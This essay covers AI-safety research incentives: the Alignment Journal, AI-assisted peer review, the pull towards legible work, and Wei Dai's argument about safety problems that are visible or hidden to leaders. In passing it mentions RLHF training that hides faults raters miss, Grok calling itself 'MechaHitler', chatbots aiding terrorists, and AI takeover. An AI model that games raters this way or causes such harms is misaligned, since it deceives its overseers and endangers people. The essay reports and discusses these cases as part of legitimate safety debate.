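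MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open to everyone, after a period of inviting selected authors. The journal's homepage then showed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. Together the manuscripts needed nine reviewers but had only three. Two had none, although any researcher can volunteer through the website. It is far too early to judge the journal, but the six unfilled places suggest that finding suitable reviewers will be harder than finding the money to pay them.

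### What AI reviewers can check

The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely, and intends to use them where participants can't easily do so. Before a paper goes out for review, a model will look for mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If this proves reliable, the system may eventually return faulty papers to authors automatically. Reviewers will probably see an AI-written report only after they submit their own, so that it doesn't shape their first impression.

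The journal is also developing a tool that uses language models to suggest reviewers. Conventional tools depend heavily on who cites whom, so they often miss when two groups are studying the same thing under different names. A language model may detect the overlap and suggest that the groups review each other's work. This would directly address the kind of research debt that leads safety researchers to rename old ideas, but the evidence that it works is so far anecdotal.

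The best evidence on AI reviewing comes from much larger venues. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI-written review, without a score or a recommendation. The reviews cost less than $1 each, and generating all of them took less than a day. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor points, and their most common complaint in open-ended comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. Only 13.8 per cent of reviewers said an AI review had changed their assessment.

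People who choose to answer a survey may not be typical, and a review can seem helpful without being right. Researchers avoided both problems in a separate test by planting errors in published papers and checking whether the reviewing system found them. Across 783 altered versions, the system's detection rate was about 21 percentage points higher than that of a single request to a model.

ICLR used AI to improve human reviews. In 2025 it scanned more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague or mistaken comments and privately sent suggestions to the reviewers. Of those who received them, 27 per cent revised their reviews. People who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time.

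Models have improved a great deal since these trials, so they may now judge importance better too. But if checking a proof comes to take almost no effort while deciding whether it matters still takes an expert, the scarce part of peer review will be expert judgement of importance, which is the part that steers research.

### Does the demand for legible work change what people study?

Everyone who rewards research has to judge it, and some work is much easier to judge. This may distort which problems researchers choose. The argument for this concern has four steps.

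1. Reviewers, employers and funders reward progress they can recognise.
2. Progress is easier to recognise on some problems than on others, and those aren't reliably the most important ones.
3. Researchers take rewards into account when they choose a problem.
4. Nobody makes up the difference by deliberately supporting the rest.

If all four are true, important problems will get too little attention, even if every paper is correct and beautifully written.

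Conference decisions support the first step. A paper that raises a score on a standard benchmark shows progress in a single number, whereas a new definition of agency may take years to prove useful. The commenter who advised Shimi to wait had felt this pressure, and so had others. Conferences have made more room for alignment since then. Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces AAAI's call for a special track on alignment at its 2026 meeting, but the first topic the call lists is how to model people's preferences accurately, one of the easier parts of the subject to turn into an experiment.

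Funders also respond to what they can recognise. Open Philanthropy, for example, increased its support for MIRI after one respected expert's praise. But the increase counts against the fourth step, because Open Philanthropy was supporting work that it still found hard to judge.

The field has moved towards experiments. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, calls it "increasingly-empirical" in passing. But the demand for legible work may not be the cause. Researchers in 2010 had no capable language models to experiment on, and MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their own theoretical programme without prompting from reviewers. To separate these explanations, someone would need to compare the problems chosen by researchers whose jobs depend on publication with those chosen by equally able researchers whose jobs don't.

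Better reviewing could reduce the distortion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one problem is twice as important as another, but reviewers recognise progress on it only 30 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for the lesser problem. If recognised progress earns credit in proportion to the problem's importance, a researcher can expect 0.6 units of credit from the important problem and 0.8 from the lesser one. A researcher who wants credit will therefore choose the lesser problem. If more knowledgeable reviewers or clearer papers raise the 30 per cent above 40, that researcher will choose the important problem instead. Researchers are rewarded for explaining difficult work well, and doing so also helps counter the drift towards less important problems.

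A specialised journal helps only with the work it accepts, and the Alignment Journal normally declines benchmark papers, tests of what models can do, and reports of what someone found inside a model, unless they include a theoretical or conceptual advance. This pressure is the opposite of that from the conferences, and experimenters may be tempted to add an unnecessary theorem. The journal also leaves out ideas too unsettled to be clearly wrong. When a reader asked whether very speculative philosophy would be welcome, one of the organisers replied that it was hard to review and that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal. The policy is reasonable for the journal, but it is also an example of the first step, since much of what MIRI called deconfusion starts out this unsettled.

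### Dai's argument about problems that leaders can't see

In November 2025, Wei Dai made a more radical argument in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, about problems that are legible to company leaders and policymakers. We call these problems visible and the others hidden, to avoid confusion with legible research. Dai acknowledges that visibility is a matter of degree.

Dai reasons that leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while a problem they can see remains open. Solving that problem brings the release closer, which leaves researchers less time to solve any hidden problems. Work on highly visible problems may therefore do little good or even cause harm, much as making AI more powerful would. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait.

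Suppose a visible problem will take six years to solve and a hidden one will take seven, and leaders release the AI as soon as they can see no open problems.

| What some extra researchers do | Release | Hidden problem at release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 6 | Unsolved, a year short |
| Solve the visible problem two years sooner | Year 4 | Unsolved, three years short |
| Solve the hidden problem two years sooner | Year 6 | Solved |
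| Show leaders the hidden problem | Year 7 | Solved |

In this example, the extra work on the visible problem succeeds completely but makes things worse. Dai also concluded in the comments that a researcher working on a hidden problem should consider moving on once it becomes visible, if other problems are still hidden.

Many commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would push companies to release a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument could be restated to cover only the problems that do hold up a release, such as a chatbot that helps terrorists on request. The logic then holds, but the conclusion is much narrower. OpenAI's plan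 to initially restrict its Astra model's strongest cyber abilities suggests that a visible danger can delay part of a release, but most safety research deals with problems that nobody has shown to delay any part of one.

Dai's argument, for example, grew out of an unexplained unease at hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One commenter answered that a poor specification of how its models should behave was extremely unlikely to make Anthropic slow down. The commenter argued that if Carlsmith stayed away, the specification would be worse and powerful AI would arrive just as soon.

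**Does solving visible problems leave the hidden ones untouched?** Dai summarises Christiano's earlier defence of work on current models as the argument that researchers may have to solve a visible problem, such as aligning today's models, before they can solve a less visible one, such as aligning systems that people can't directly supervise. In the example above, this defence would succeed if solving the visible problem early also brought the solution to the hidden one forward by three years. Dai questions how strong such dependencies are, and asks whether working on still less visible problems would be safer.

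Another commenter thought the opposite, that progress on visible problems often made hidden ones worse. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This training can remove the faults that raters notice while leaving, or even rewarding, the ones they don't. This criticism is harder to dismiss than Dai's original argument because it doesn't depend on what leaders will do. But it applies to particular methods, and someone would have to show the damage for each one.

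Problems often become easier to solve as they become visible, because researchers can then reproduce them in experiments. A commenter argued that the best time to work on a danger may be just before systems become capable enough to cause it, when it is most visible. Dai's comparison explicitly assumes that visible and hidden problems are equally easy to work on, but they seldom are.

Dai's post gave no examples of hidden problems, and several readers complained. One wrote that without them, the advice might draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems and towards "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai had left them out on purpose, expecting most readers to misunderstand an example or deny that it was a problem, which could distract them from the general argument. That is a real difficulty, but critics can't test a claim about unnamed problems.

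Dai soon gave way, and on 9 November *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* collected years of posts and comments on such problems. One is that AI may give people enough power to corrupt them. Another is that human morality may be largely a by-product of competition for status, so an AI that faithfully extended it could produce frightening results. Dai also argues that the risks from AI are so many and separate that a short pause in development would achieve surprisingly little.

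Some of these have become more visible over time, perhaps partly because of Dai's efforts. One critic suggested asking for problems that once looked like navel-gazing and that people now accept as obviously important, which is the right test. A record of such cases, along with the supposed problems that came to nothing, would show how far to trust the next warning. The critic also suspected that most of the philosophical questions could wait until people had built a powerful AI, provided it accepted correction. But somebody would then have to decide who may correct it, which the critic agreed was a disadvantage.

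Another reply was that people already reason this way. One commenter found the core of the argument in a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who looked for problems that AI companies weren't working on. On this reading, experimental researchers also think the problems they work on are hidden, because executives don't yet understand them. They dispute whether these problems will become obvious as AI improves. If so, researchers should prepare solutions now and wait for executives to recognize the problems, but otherwise someone has to persuade them.

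### Explaining a problem to people who can act on it

Dai's sense of "legible" overlaps here with the one that applies to research, because a problem becomes visible to leaders when somebody explains it to them. Dai describes much of a career's output as "legibilizing work". This work takes a distiller's skills, such as finding an example and separating the premises, but the readers are different. An alignment researcher reading about a flaw in a training method wants to know how to reproduce it. An executive wants to know which product it affects, how likely it is to cause harm and what would count as fixing it. A paper can fully answer the researcher's question without answering any of the executive's.

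Visibility also varies between audiences. One commenter described MIRI's move into public advocacy as an attempt to show everyone else what safety researchers already saw. Dai thought MIRI was concentrating too much on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over. If someone found a convincing solution to that problem, the public might see no reason left for caution, even though other problems remained.

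Dai ends the list of problems by admitting some hopelessness about ever explaining them all. The alternative, which came out of a discussion with another commenter, is to convince decision-makers that important problems they can't see probably exist, so that they stop treating an empty list of known problems as permission to go ahead. This needs one explanation instead of dozens, but it gives leaders very little to act on. There could always be another hidden problem, however much work researchers finish, so leaders can't use the warning to decide when a system is safe enough to release. A leader could more easily act on a specific demand, such as having independent researchers look for neglected problems before each major release and publish what they find.

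The earlier formula, which values an explanation by the reading time it saves, can undervalue explanations of this kind. Saving an hour each for 20 executives and officials would justify very little time spent writing. But if the explanation persuades them to delay a dangerous release, the delay matters far more than the hours saved. Researchers who judge an explanation only by how many colleagues will read it will therefore put too little effort into explaining problems to the few people who decide what to release.
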